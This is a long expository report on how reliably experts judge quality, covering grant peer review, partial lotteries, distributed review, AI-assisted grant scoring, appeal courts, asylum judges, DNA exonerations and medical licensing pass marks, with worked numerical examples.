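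Two earlier studies at single NIH institutes found no correlation between percentiles and productivity. One covered just over 400 grants, too few to reliably detect a relationship as weak as the one in Fang's data. The other covered 1,492, which would usually have been enough. In a literature review quoted by Hesselberg and colleagues, Guthrie and colleagues call peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

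### The research that nobody funded

All of this evidence comes from applications that were funded. Suppose a panel receives 100 proposals, of which 20 are equally good and 80 are worthless, and it funds the 20 good ones. Any differences in their results are luck, so the panel's scores can't predict them. The scores would look useless in a study of the funded grants, even though the panel made no mistakes. The study's results would look the same if all 100 proposals had been equally good and the panel had chosen 20 at random.

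The grants with poor scores in Li and Agha's data only partly fill the gap. A government report that Fang and colleagues cite found that 13% of the R01 applications funded in 2003–2007 had scores worse than the payline. But institute staff chose these applications as exceptions, perhaps because they saw promise that the reviewers had missed. These grants may have produced better results than a typical application with the same score would have, or worse results because their budgets were smaller.

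According to Erosheva and colleagues, US agencies have used exemptions in the freedom of information law to try to keep rejected applications private. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, argues that NIH should publish the scores of all applications, funded or not, so that outsiders could check whether the agency supports a wide range of ideas or favours a few theories.

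Publishing them would allow much better studies of agreement, free of range restriction. It would not show what the rejected projects would have produced if NIH had funded them. Some would go ahead with other funding, but these would probably be the most promising. To find out, NIH would have to fund a random sample of applications with poor scores and follow them for years. Partial lotteries do something similar, but usually only among proposals that reviewers already consider good.

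### A proposal to withhold the scores

In August 2026 NIH proposed withholding final scores from applicants, institute staff and advisory councils. Panels would still vote and NIH would still calculate the scores, but it would tell these groups only whether an application was in the top 25% ("most competitive"), in the next 25% ("competitive") or not discussed. They would still get the written critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores for individual criteria. One of NIH's reasons is that overall scores are an imperfect way to tell applications apart. It also wants staff to pay more attention to the critiques and to the institute's priorities. Comments closed on 13 October.

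Fang's results support NIH on the narrow point that a few percentile points mean little near the payline. But categories have boundaries too, so an application at the 25th percentile would get a different label from one at the 26th. At a success rate of 13%, an institute could also fund only about half of the applications in the top category, and staff would have to choose among them without knowing how the panel had ranked them. Fang and colleagues found that grants with the very best percentiles did tend to have more citations, and staff could no longer tell which applications had those percentiles. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that peer review would become more of an eligibility screen, and that outsiders would find it harder to see when an institute had overruled the reviewers.

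None of these studies tested the judgment of staff, so it is unknown whether they would choose better without the scores. Marcum warns that staff may make their own undocumented rankings from the critiques. Reviewers may also change what they write. DrugMonkey says that nearly all reviewers already adjust their supposedly objective scores to tell staff whether to fund an application, and wonders whether they should now send that message in their comments, for instance by praising whatever the agency's leaders currently favour.

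## Partial lotteries and applicants as reviewers: funders' answers to unreliable scores

If experts can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't rank the good ones, a funder could stop ranking them and draw lots. Fang and Casadevall suggested this in 2016, the same year they found in a study of NIH grants that percentiles barely predict which strong applications will do well. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers decide which proposals deserve funding, and the funder chooses among those at random. Other funders have tried to make the scores more reliable by collecting many more reviews from the applicants themselves.

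### The case for drawing lots

The argument for partial lotteries assumes that reviewers can weed out the poor proposals. Among the rest, a proposal's average score depends largely on who happened to review it, so choosing the highest scores is already partly a lottery. Drawing openly at random from these proposals would therefore lose little accuracy, and it would remove bias from the last step because an applicant's fame can't affect a random draw.

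A draw may also save panellists time. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) repeats an argument that they can "agree to disagree" about proposals near the funding line and leave the choice to chance. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that applicants may spend less time writing for a lottery, because they only have to meet a threshold instead of beating each other. A lottery should therefore fund less valuable projects on average but waste less of researchers' time.

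### What a weak signal is worth

Critics reply that even a small difference in scores carries some information. Suppose a funder has money for one of two proposals, whose average scores differ by 0.2 on a six-point scale. Each has three reviews, and reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.82, so the probability that the higher-scoring proposal is really better is at most about 60%. If the better proposal would produce research worth 10 and the other research worth 6, the expected values are:

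Ranking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4

Draw: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.0

Ranking gives 5% more than a draw and requires nothing extra once the reviewers have scored the proposals. A draw is worthwhile only if it saves enough time or removes enough bias to make up the difference.

The loss is larger when the draw covers many proposals of varying quality. Suppose the scores of all the fundable proposals have a reliability of 0.2, and the funder can afford a third of them. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring third will average 0.49 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 0 for a random third and 1.09 for the true best third. The gain is proportional to the square root of reliability, so a reliability of only 0.05 would still give half the gain. But a prejudice that all the reviewers share also raises reliability, so the real gain may be smaller.

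### How wide to make the draw

Many funders draw lots among all the proposals above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this method can fund one proposal and reject a clearly better one. A common alternative is to fund the best proposals outright, reject the weakest and draw lots among the rest.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the uncertainty in the scores to decide which proposals to fund or reject outright and which to enter in a draw. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, estimate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better. If there is a 10% chance that B is better than A and a 40% chance that C is, A's expected rank is 1.5. They also calculate a range of plausible ranks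 for each proposal, and only proposals of similar quality whose range includes the funding line enter the draw. More consistent reviews narrow these ranges, so fewer proposals enter the draw.

Any lottery with a cut-off for entry is still sensitive to small differences in score near that cut-off. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, two proposals each have a 1/2 chance of the last award. A small rise in a third proposal's score brings it into the draw, which raises its chance from zero to 1/3 and lowers the others' to 1/3. The paper proposes a lottery in which the chance of funding rises gradually with the score.

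### Did the draw change the winners, or did the applicants change?

In 2022 the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its Small Research Grants by partial lottery. Its fellows check applications against a quality threshold, which about 60% pass, and a draw decides which of those get funded. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants has risen by about 70%, with more than 1,100 applications in the latest round. Roughly as many applicants now enter the draw as used to apply to the whole scheme. Researchers therefore spend more time applying in total, unless each applicant spends about 40% less time on the form than before.

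The mix of applicants and winners also changed:

| | Applications, before | Applications, after | Awards, before | Awards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British researchers | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British researchers | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Most of the change in awards to Asian researchers comes from the change in who applied. Before the lottery, their share of awards was 85% of their share of applications. At that ratio, 19% of applications would have given them about 16% of awards. The new selection process therefore explains only about one percentage point of the six-point change, and even that could be due to rounding. They still win slightly less than their share of applications. A fair draw can produce such a gap only by chance, so any lasting gap must come from the threshold, where fellows still judge applications.

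The lottery may have changed who won mainly by changing who applied. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared changes in the scheme's applicants with changes in applicants to two of the Academy's fellowship programmes, to account for trends unrelated to the switch. They estimate that the switch attracted about 500 more applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

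At the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, the draw seems to have mattered more. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* describes the foundation's "Experiment!" scheme for risky ideas in science and engineering, which made 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications. A jury that couldn't see applicants' names sorted the shortlisted proposals into "top", "entry in lottery" and "not fundable". The foundation funded some proposals chosen by the jury and others drawn by lot from the first two categories. More of the grants went to women, early-career researchers and small fields, although the applicant pool stayed much the same.

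The projects chosen by the jury and those chosen by the draw produced very similar numbers of publications and patents, and had similar effects on careers. This suggests that the draw lost little, but with at most 183 grants to compare, a modest loss would be hard to detect. The draw also included proposals that the jury had rated "top".

### The UK Metascience Unit's verdict

The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, has tested partial lotteries in simulations and trials. In *A year in metascience (2025)*, it concludes that there is not enough evidence to call them a highly effective tool. One reason, according to Coe in *Metascience comes of age*, is that finding the proposals near the cut-off takes much of the reviewing work that a lottery is meant to avoid. Coe also asks why a whole mark should matter if 0.2 of a mark is too small to matter.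 The Swiss method addresses this by calculating, from how much the reviewers disagree, how large a difference has to be to matter.

A draw among applicants near the funding line may also do little to reduce bias. Hulkes, Brophy and Steyn (2025), in *Reliability, bias and randomisation in peer review*, simulated funding decisions and found that the partial lotteries funders typically use hardly changed the bias, and that randomisation could make the decisions less reliable. If reviewers mark down applicants from unknown universities, many of those applicants will never reach the draw.

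### Applicants who review one another

Under *distributed peer review*, researchers who apply for a grant agree to review several of the competing proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Astronomers developed the method to allocate telescope time. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) notes that the US National Science Foundation tried it in 2013 with 131 applications but never published a report.

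Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, describes the safeguards for one trial in *Distributed Peer Review* (2025). The trial awarded fellowships for studying how AI is changing science, and each applicant had four weeks to review about eight applications. UKRI divided the applicants into two pools, and each pool reviewed the other, so that nobody scored a direct competitor. This works only if each pool has its own awards, because otherwise applicants could still gain by marking down the other pool.

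UKRI also ensured that no two applicants reviewed each other, so they couldn't trade good scores. Independent moderators looked for low scores without clear reasons, and anyone who tried to manipulate the results risked losing their own application. UKRI automatically rejected the applications of anyone who missed the deadline.

The Volkswagen Foundation's trial instead left out extreme scores. Suppose nine reviewers give a proposal 1, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The average is 6.4, or 7 without the highest and lowest scores. The 1 might have come from a hostile rival or from the only reviewer who noticed a fatal flaw.

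Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, writes that the researchers found no sign of strategic scoring in the Volkswagen trial. That is only moderately reassuring, because honest reviewers disagree so much that a rival who deliberately gives a 5 instead of a 7 would be hard to detect.

### Applicants against a panel

In the Volkswagen trial, applicants and a conventional panel assessed the same 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences. The foundation funded all 18 proposals that either group recommended.

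| | Applicants | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 323 | 8, plus foundation staff |
| Total time spent | 1,763 hours | 279 hours |
| Duration | 6 weeks | 13–14 weeks |
| Proposals recommended | 10 | 11 |

The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* lists "less review effort" as a benefit because average time per reviewer fell by about 60%. But total review time rose more than sixfold (Stafford 2025; figures above). In return, applicants received nine or ten reviews each, and the foundation no longer had to find reviewers.

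Only three proposals won the support of both groups. The two groups agreed more at earlier stages (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025, *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*). Of the applicants' ten choices, nine were among the 70 proposals that staff shortlisted for the panel, and eight were among the 42 that the panel discussed. Ten proposals picked at random would have included about five from the shortlist and three that the panel discussed.

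The last step was much closer to chance. If the panel had picked its 11 winners at random from the 42 proposals it discussed, it would have chosen about two of the applicants' eight, and it chose three. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that experts can sort proposals roughly and still disagree about which are best.

The applicants might not have made the same choices twice either. *Applicants as reviewers* describes 500 simulated repeats of the selection, each using a random sample of the actual reviews. On average, 5.5 of the ten original winners won again. A real repeat would probably overlap less, because the simulation reuses scores that already include the luck of the first round.

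Published accounts of the trial conflict on how much the reviewers agreed. Stafford attributes 19% of the variation in scores to differences between proposals, while *Applicants as reviewers* puts it at 9%. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten reviews would have a reliability of 0.70 using Stafford's figure and 0.49 using the other.

Stafford also argues that no number of reviews would produce a stable ranking. A trial with about ten reviews per proposal cannot show this. The average score from enough independent reviewers will stabilize even if they apply different standards, although separating two very similar proposals might take hundreds of reviewers.

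### More reviewers, more agreement

The UK trial took about three months less than usual, and decisions came 53–65% faster than in typical UKRI funding rounds. According to the UK Metascience Unit, the ICC rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much of that rise we should expect from averaging alone. If three reviewers have a reliability of 0.4, a single reviewer has

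r = 0.4 / (3 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.18

and nine should have

9 × 0.18 / (1 + 8 × 0.18) ≈ 0.67

This rounds to the reported 0.7. Averaging more reviews therefore explains the whole improvement, even if applicants are not unusually good reviewers. If each reviewer had the reliability of 0.34 that Erosheva and colleagues found for a single NIH reviewer, four reviewers would be as reliable as these nine. The comparison is rough, because the NIH applications may have varied more in quality.

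Distributed peer review makes it easy to get nine reviews per proposal. Stafford and Butters, in *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction*, report that one major UK funder sends about ten invitations for every review it receives, so getting nine through ordinary invitations would take about 90. But Coe reports that 66% of applicants surveyed disagreed that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application. Neither trial has yet shown whether applicants choose better research than panels do.

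### UKRI's measures from October 2026

The number of UKRI grants halved over seven years while applications rose by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. These figures imply that the success rate fell by more than 70%. UKRI wants to at least halve the time it takes to process applications by 2031, and in September 2026 it announced eight measures to start in October. They include wider use of distributed peer review but not partial lotteries.

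UKRI will also limit applications to some competitions, make fewer but larger awards for government priorities, and interview applicants for higher-risk grants. Programme directors will have more freedom to choose how to assess proposals. UKRI will test scoring that weighs excellence against a competition's strategic aims, and will test letting its staff reject weak applications before review.

Limits on applications can shift selection from funders to universities without improving it. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, cites an earlier review's warning that universities forced to choose which proposals to submit may be less experienced at doing so.

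The eighth measure is to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with UKRI's decisions on them. CRANE, a network that UKRI funds, had already used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity competition before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics protested, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported.

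An earlier comparison of this kind suggests what UKRI's trial might find. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026), six open models scored 2,267 applications to two of UKRI's research councils. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with funding panel members' scores was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. The models were small, so the strongest current ones may do better.

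Past decisions are a poor standard for testing an AI system, however. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24 only because both partly track quality, then a perfect judge's scores would correlate with a single reviewer's at only √0.24, or about 0.49. An AI system could disagree with many of UKRI's past decisions because it judged badly or because the decisions were noisy, and it could match them closely by copying the reviewers' biases.

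## Courts of appeal: a second judge over the first

Someone who loses a court case in the United States generally has a right to ask other judges to overturn the decision. The main exception is an acquittal, which the prosecution can't appeal. By contrast, a researcher whose proposal is assigned an unlucky set of reviewers can usually only apply again.

At trial, one judge, often with a jury, hears the evidence and decides what happened. The first appeal usually goes to a panel of three judges at an intermediate court. The loser can then ask a supreme court to hear the case, but supreme courts mostly choose their own cases and take only a fraction of those brought to them. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, points out that a typical litigant effectively gets only one appeal.

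### What the second judges may look at

Neither side can introduce new evidence on appeal. WomensLaw's *What is an appeal?* explains that the judges look only at what people said and did in the trial court. The person appealing has to name specific mistakes.

The *standard of review* determines how closely the judges examine an alleged mistake. Family Lawyer Magazine describes a spectrum from no deference on questions of law to nearly complete deference on matters of discretion, with findings of fact in between. Suppose a trial judge orders an insurer to pay for a flooded shop. If the insurer argues that the judge misread the policy, the appeal court reads the policy for itself. If the insurer disputes the date of the flood, the court will overturn the judge's finding only for a clear error, because the judge heard the witnesses and the court has only a transcript. If the insurer objects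 to the judge's refusal to postpone the trial, which is a matter of discretion, it will almost certainly lose.

Under the *harmless error* rule, an appeal based on a genuine mistake still fails if the mistake probably made no difference to the outcome. The test is stricter for violations of a criminal defendant's constitutional rights, where the prosecution must show beyond reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict.

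In some cases the panel publishes an opinion that explains its reasons and sets a *precedent*, which lower courts under its authority must follow. It decides many others with a short unpublished order. Newman (1992), in *A Study of Appellate Reversals*, examined 2,025 decisions of the federal appeal court in New York where Newman was a judge. The court changed the trial court's judgment at least partly in 46% of its published opinions but only 3% of its unpublished orders, so anyone who reads only the published opinions will greatly overestimate how often appeals succeed.

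The court changed 491 judgments, or 24%. In 153 of these, it disagreed with the trial court about the meaning of a statute, contract or similar document. It rejected the trial court's assessment of the facts in only 29, for example because the evidence could not support the verdict. Newman concluded that most reversals came from points of law on which reasonable judges could differ.

### Why let the loser decide?

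Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals can reduce errors more cheaply than having senior judges check a random sample of trials or spending more on the trials themselves, because losers often know whether the court made a mistake. If those with good grounds appeal and the others don't, the higher court spends its time on the cases most likely to be wrong.

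Suppose that an appeal court reverses 70% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, and that a reversal is worth $100,000 to the loser of the trial. Before costs, the loser can expect to gain $70,000 by appealing a wrong decision and $10,000 by appealing a right one. If an appeal costs the loser $30,000, only those who lost because of a wrong decision will appeal.

| | Appeals | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Wrong results left |
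|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Only wronged losers appeal | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Every loser appeals | 1,000 | 70 | 90 | 120 |

If every loser appealed, there would be more wrong results than with no appeals at all, because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose instead that 1,000 trials have a 10% error rate and only the 100 wronged losers appeal. Their appeals might cost both sides and the courts $5 million in total. Spending that money on the trials instead would add $5,000 to the budget of each. To do as well as the appeals, the extra spending would have to cut the error rate from 10% to 3%.

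The argument requires that losers can recognise mistakes, and that the appeal court is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. The cost of appealing must also fall between the two expected gains, here $10,000 and $70,000. A government can adjust that cost with fees or subsidies, but a loser who doesn't have the $30,000 to appeal won't do so, however strong the case.

Appeal judges must also ignore the fact that the loser chose to appeal. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objects that if only wronged losers appealed, sensible judges would infer an error from every appeal and always reverse. All losers would then appeal, and the sorting would break down. Shavell answers that procedural rules should require judges to consider only what happened at trial, but Schwartz doubts that rational judges would obey. Schwartz also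 objects that the model lets losers choose whether to appeal but takes the cases that reach trial as given, and so may understate the value of improving trials.

In practice, the choice to appeal separates wronged losers from the rest less neatly than in the example. About three-quarters of US appeals fail (Shavell 2010, *On the Design of the Appeals Process*). If appeal courts reversed 70% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones, as above, about a quarter of appeals would come from wronged losers. That is still well above the 10% in a random sample of trials.

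Shavell proposes letting losers ask for a cheap preliminary review instead of a full appeal. If an appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, a case with a 25% chance of success has an expected value of only $62,500, so a full appeal isn't worth its cost. If a $20,000 review sorted such cases into those with a 90% chance and those with a 10% chance, about 19% would fall in the first group. Hearing each of those would bring an average net benefit of $125,000. That is about $23,400 for every case reviewed, slightly more than the review costs.

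### How appeals can lead fair judges to rule wrongly

Appeals also affect the first decision. Shavell argues elsewhere that the threat of reversal makes judges decide better. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, uses a mathematical model to show that the same threat can make them decide worse, even if they have no prejudice and agree with the higher court about the law. In the model, a trial judge chooses how hard to investigate a case and then rules on it while still unsure who is right. The loser then decides how much effort to put into finding a mistake and proving it to the appeal court.

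In a simplified example, a tenant without a lawyer sues a rich landlord, and the judge thinks there is a 55% chance that the tenant is right. If the judge wrongly rules against the landlord, his lawyers will win the appeal 80% of the time. If the judge wrongly rules against the tenant, the tenant will win the appeal only 20% of the time. Appeals never overturn correct rulings. A ruling for the tenant has a 45% chance of being wrong, so its risk of reversal is 0.45 × 0.8, or 36%. The risk for a ruling in the landlord's favour is 0.55 × 0.2, or 11%. A judge who mainly wants to avoid reversal will rule for the landlord, although the tenant has the better case.

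The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the judge cares only about the final result and thinks there is a 40% chance that the tenant is right. Ruling for the tenant leaves a 12% chance of a wrong final result (0.6 × 0.2), while ruling for the landlord leaves a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8). So the judge will rule for the tenant and rely on the landlord's lawyers to get any mistake corrected.

Judges in Hübert's model may also work less hard on a case if they expect the loser to find their mistakes. Assigning cases randomly doesn't solve these problems, and it can add errors by giving cases to judges poorly suited to them. The model can't show how often any of this happens, but unequal opponents are common. Among federal civil rights cases filed in 2016, 26% had a plaintiff without a lawyer and 2% had a defendant without one.

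### The luck of the draw in asylum courts

Random assignment makes it possible to measure how much judges differ. In the United States, immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2008) documented large differences between these judges, and the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, now publishes each judge's record. TRAC explains that judges who hear enough randomly assigned cases should each get a similar mix of strong and weak claims.

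TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) found the widest gap in San Francisco, where one judge denied 1.3% of claims and another denied 91.6%. If both had heard the same 1,000 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 903, and one of them would have been wrong each time. However, the figures cover six years, so judges who served at different times may have had different cases, and a large court is more likely to include an extreme judge. Neither explanation seems likely to account for most of a 90-percentage-point gap.

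The denial rate has since risen sharply, to 94% in June 2026 from 50% two years earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump*. If each judge denies 94% of claims, two judges would agree on about 89% of them by chance.

The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to rules that restrict asylum for people who arrived at the Mexican border, the first of which dates from the Biden administration. The judges have also changed, as the Trump administration fired many and the courts recently hired several hundred new ones (TRAC, 2026). Bookey and Henderson (2025) point out that such statistics leave out the type of persecution applicants feared and the legal grounds for denial. Without these details, nobody can tell whether judges used to grant too many claims or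 now grant too few.

### What DNA showed about criminal appeals

Criminal courts also usually have no way to check a verdict except against the evidence the jury heard. DNA testing provided another way for some crimes in which the attacker left blood, semen or hair. Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction in *Judging Innocence* (2008). Nearly all had been convicted of rape, murder or both. Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped convict 79% of them, forensic evidence had helped convict 57%, and 16% had falsely confessed.

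Courts had issued written decisions on the appeals of 133 of these people before DNA cleared them. Garrett excluded 12 death penalty cases, in which reversals are far more common, and paired each of the other 121 with a randomly chosen case that had no DNA test. Each paired case came from the same state, involved the same crimes and had a written decision from the same year.

| | Later cleared by DNA | Comparison cases |
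|---|---|---|
| Cases | 121 | 121 |
| Won a reversal | 11 (9.1%) | 12 (9.9%) |

The people who were certainly innocent won one fewer reversal than the others. Garrett counted only reversals that survived further appeal and gave the defendant a new trial. The figures cover the first appeal and prisoners' later challenges, either in state court or by federal *habeas corpus* petition.

The arguments that the 133 made, and how those arguments fared, help to explain why.

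| Argument | People who raised it | People who won a reversal on it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial judge broke state rules of evidence | 80 | 6 |
| The evidence was too weak to convict | 60 | 1 |
| The defence lawyer was incompetent | 38 | 4 |
| The police steered the eyewitness | 29 | 0 |
| The prosecution hid helpful evidence | 21 | 3 |
| The police forced a confession | 16 | 0 |
| New evidence shows innocence | 16 | 0 |

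The law gave these people few ways to argue that they were innocent. One was to argue that the evidence against them was too weak, but they then had to show that no rational juror could have convicted them, even with the evidence read in the way that most favoured the prosecution. Testimony from an honest but mistaken eyewitness easily passes that test, because on paper it looks the same as testimony from one who is right. Before DNA testing, most of the prisoners probably had no new evidence to offer.

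In half of the 133 cases, a court referred to the prisoner's guilt, relying on a trial record that contained the false evidence. In 21 cases, a court accepted that there had been an error at trial but called it harmless. In 13 cases, or 10%, a court described the evidence of guilt as "overwhelming", against 8% of the comparison cases.

One of the 13 was Ronnie Bullock, whom an Illinois court sentenced to 60 years for raping a nine-year-old girl. The girl had picked him out of a line-up, as had a twelve-year-old victim of a similar attack. An appeal court rejected his complaint about how the police had obtained the identification. State and federal courts turned down three later petitions, and DNA testing cleared him after he had spent more than eleven years in prison.

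Even a new trial didn't necessarily help. Eighteen of the 133 won a reversal, including seven who had received death sentences. Prosecutors retried 12 of the 18, and new juries wrongly convicted all 12 again. DNA cleared the other six before their retrials. If wrongful convictions came only from random differences between juries, the second juries should often have acquitted. In many cases, they probably convicted again because they heard much of the same misleading evidence.

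### What the 121 pairs leave open

The study can't show how many innocent people win their appeals, because people freed on appeal don't need a DNA test. Suppose juries convict 100 innocent people and appeal courts reverse 50 of the convictions. At retrial, 45 go free and juries convict the other five again. If DNA later clears the 55 still in prison, a researcher will find that only five of them, or 9.1%, had won a reversal, although appeal courts had caught half the errors. Garrett describes the work as a study of the system's known failures.

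The comparison group doesn't have this problem, because it can include people who went free after a reversal. The design therefore makes the courts look worse at detecting innocence than they are. Some of the comparison prisoners may also have been innocent. A better comparison would be with people whose guilt had been confirmed by DNA, but Garrett found only 36 such cases with written decisions, and 15 of those involved the death penalty.

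The samples are also small, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the innocent group's reversal rate runs from 8 percentage points below the comparison group's to 7 points above it. More of the comparison cases involved rape by someone the victim knew, where the dispute is usually about consent, not who did it.

What the courts wrote is stronger evidence than the matching reversal rates. Judges repeatedly described false evidence as convincing, although we can't tell from this how often they do so in other cases. The US Supreme Court declined without explanation to hear 30 petitions from people in the study. It heard one, from Larry Youngblood, who complained that the police had failed to preserve biological evidence, and ruled against him. Twelve years later, a test of the degraded samples, made possible by better technology, cleared him.

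### Do appeal judges lean towards agreeing?

Appeal judges may defer to lower courts more than the rules require. Edwards (2019), in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*, reports that appeal courts uphold roughly 90% of decisions. To test whether the earlier ruling influences the result, Edwards gave appeals to students of law and political science and randomly varied which side had won in the lower court. The students were more likely to rule for the side that had already won. Edwards estimates that this *affirmation bias* could raise the rate at which courts uphold decisions by as much as 7%, which would explain only a small part of the 90%. Experienced judges may also behave differently from students.

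Halberstam, in *Trial and Error*, found that larger appeal panels reverse more often. State supreme courts with five judges reversed 28% of the decisions they reviewed in 1995–1998. Those with seven reversed 3 to 4 percentage points more, and those with nine another 9 to 10 points. Within the same court, each extra judge on a case raised the chance of reversal by about 2 points.

Halberstam takes this as a sign that larger panels decide worse, perhaps because each member makes less effort. Let q be the share of lower-court decisions that are right and p the probability that the panel rules correctly. The panel reverses a share of decisions equal to

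q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

If 80% of the decisions under appeal are right, a panel that is correct 90% of the time reverses 26% of them, and one that is correct 80% of the time reverses 32%. The less accurate panel reverses more because most of the decisions are right, so most of its additional mistakes are reversals.

This reasoning assumes that a panel recognises right and wrong decisions equally well, but a panel with an affirmation bias is better at recognising right ones. Suppose that such a panel upholds 95% of right decisions but reverses only half of the wrong ones, and reverses 14% of all decisions. If extra judges helped it to catch 80% of the wrong ones, its reversal rate would rise to 20% and its accuracy would rise from 86% to 92%. We can't tell from the reversal rate alone which of these is happening. Only five states have courts of nine, and larger supreme courts may also choose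 to hear different cases, although Halberstam found little sign of this.

Howell asked whether adding judges to a court, so that each has fewer cases, changes how often it reverses decisions. Busy judges might uphold a decision without much thought because most decisions are correct. Howell collected more than 700,000 opinions issued by 24 state appeal courts between 1970 and 2024, along with the laws that created new judgeships. Each extra judge raised the reversal rate by an estimated 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.3. For a court that gains six judges, that could mean anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8, and a rise of 8 would be large when fewer than 10% of appeals succeed.

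Only four of the courts had gained four or more judges at once, and the software that sorted opinions into reversals and affirmances disagreed with a human reader about 14% of the time. The mix of published and unpublished opinions in the database also varies by court, and in Virginia, one of the four, only a third of the opinions were published. To test the data, Howell repeated a 2011 study by Bert Huang. Huang had found that a surge of immigration cases made two federal courts less likely to reverse civil decisions. Howell reproduced that result with Huang's original data but not with Howell's own database, so a real effect of workload could have gone undetected in the state courts too.

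## Licensing boards in medicine and other trades

A medical licensing board judges a doctor, usually near the start of a career, and then lets that doctor treat thousands of patients without checking most of the results. Referees, grant panels and appeal courts, by contrast, judge one piece of work at a time. Many other trades also license the worker. According to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*, licensing laws affect nearly 30% of US workers, including electricians, contractors and interior designers.

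### From medical school to renewal

In the United States, a future hospital doctor finishes medical school, passes national examinations and completes a residency, which is several years of supervised training. A state medical board grants the licence to practise. Certification in a specialty is separate. Almost all residents in internal medicine take a final examination run by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), a private nonprofit organisation (Medical Xpress, 2024).

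Certified doctors must then show that they have kept their knowledge up to date. Since 2022 they have been able to answer up to 30 open-book questions a quarter instead of taking a long examination every ten years. They see at once whether each answer was right. ABIM (2025) says they pass or fail at the end of a five-year cycle. The state board handles complaints and can reprimand doctors, restrict their practice, or suspend or revoke their licences.

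Some countries have also tested how doctors behave with patients. From 1993, Canada required a clinical examination with 20 cases. Candidates examined people trained to act as patients while a physician marked each candidate against a checklist.

### Where to put the pass mark

No fact determines how many questions a safe doctor should get right in a written examination, even though most of the questions have a right answer. Many examining bodies set the pass mark using the *Angoff method*, in which a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. Each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Judges who find this difficult can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get the question right, according to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*. The organisers average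 the estimates for each question and add up the averages.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Question 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The pass mark here is 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. If next year's questions are harder, the judges' estimates should fall, which will lower the pass mark. Passing a fixed share of candidates would instead let weak doctors through in a weak year and fail competent ones in a strong year.

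The pass mark depends on who the judges are. If each judge's answers followed the same pattern across a 200-question examination, Judge 3 alone would set the pass mark at 107 and Judge 2 alone would set it at 133. A candidate with 125 right answers would pass under Judge 3 but fail under Judge 2. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* notes that judges may have very different ideas of a borderline candidate, and that specialists may not know what level candidates normally reach. The method is nonetheless widely used, including for the first part of the US medical licensing examination.

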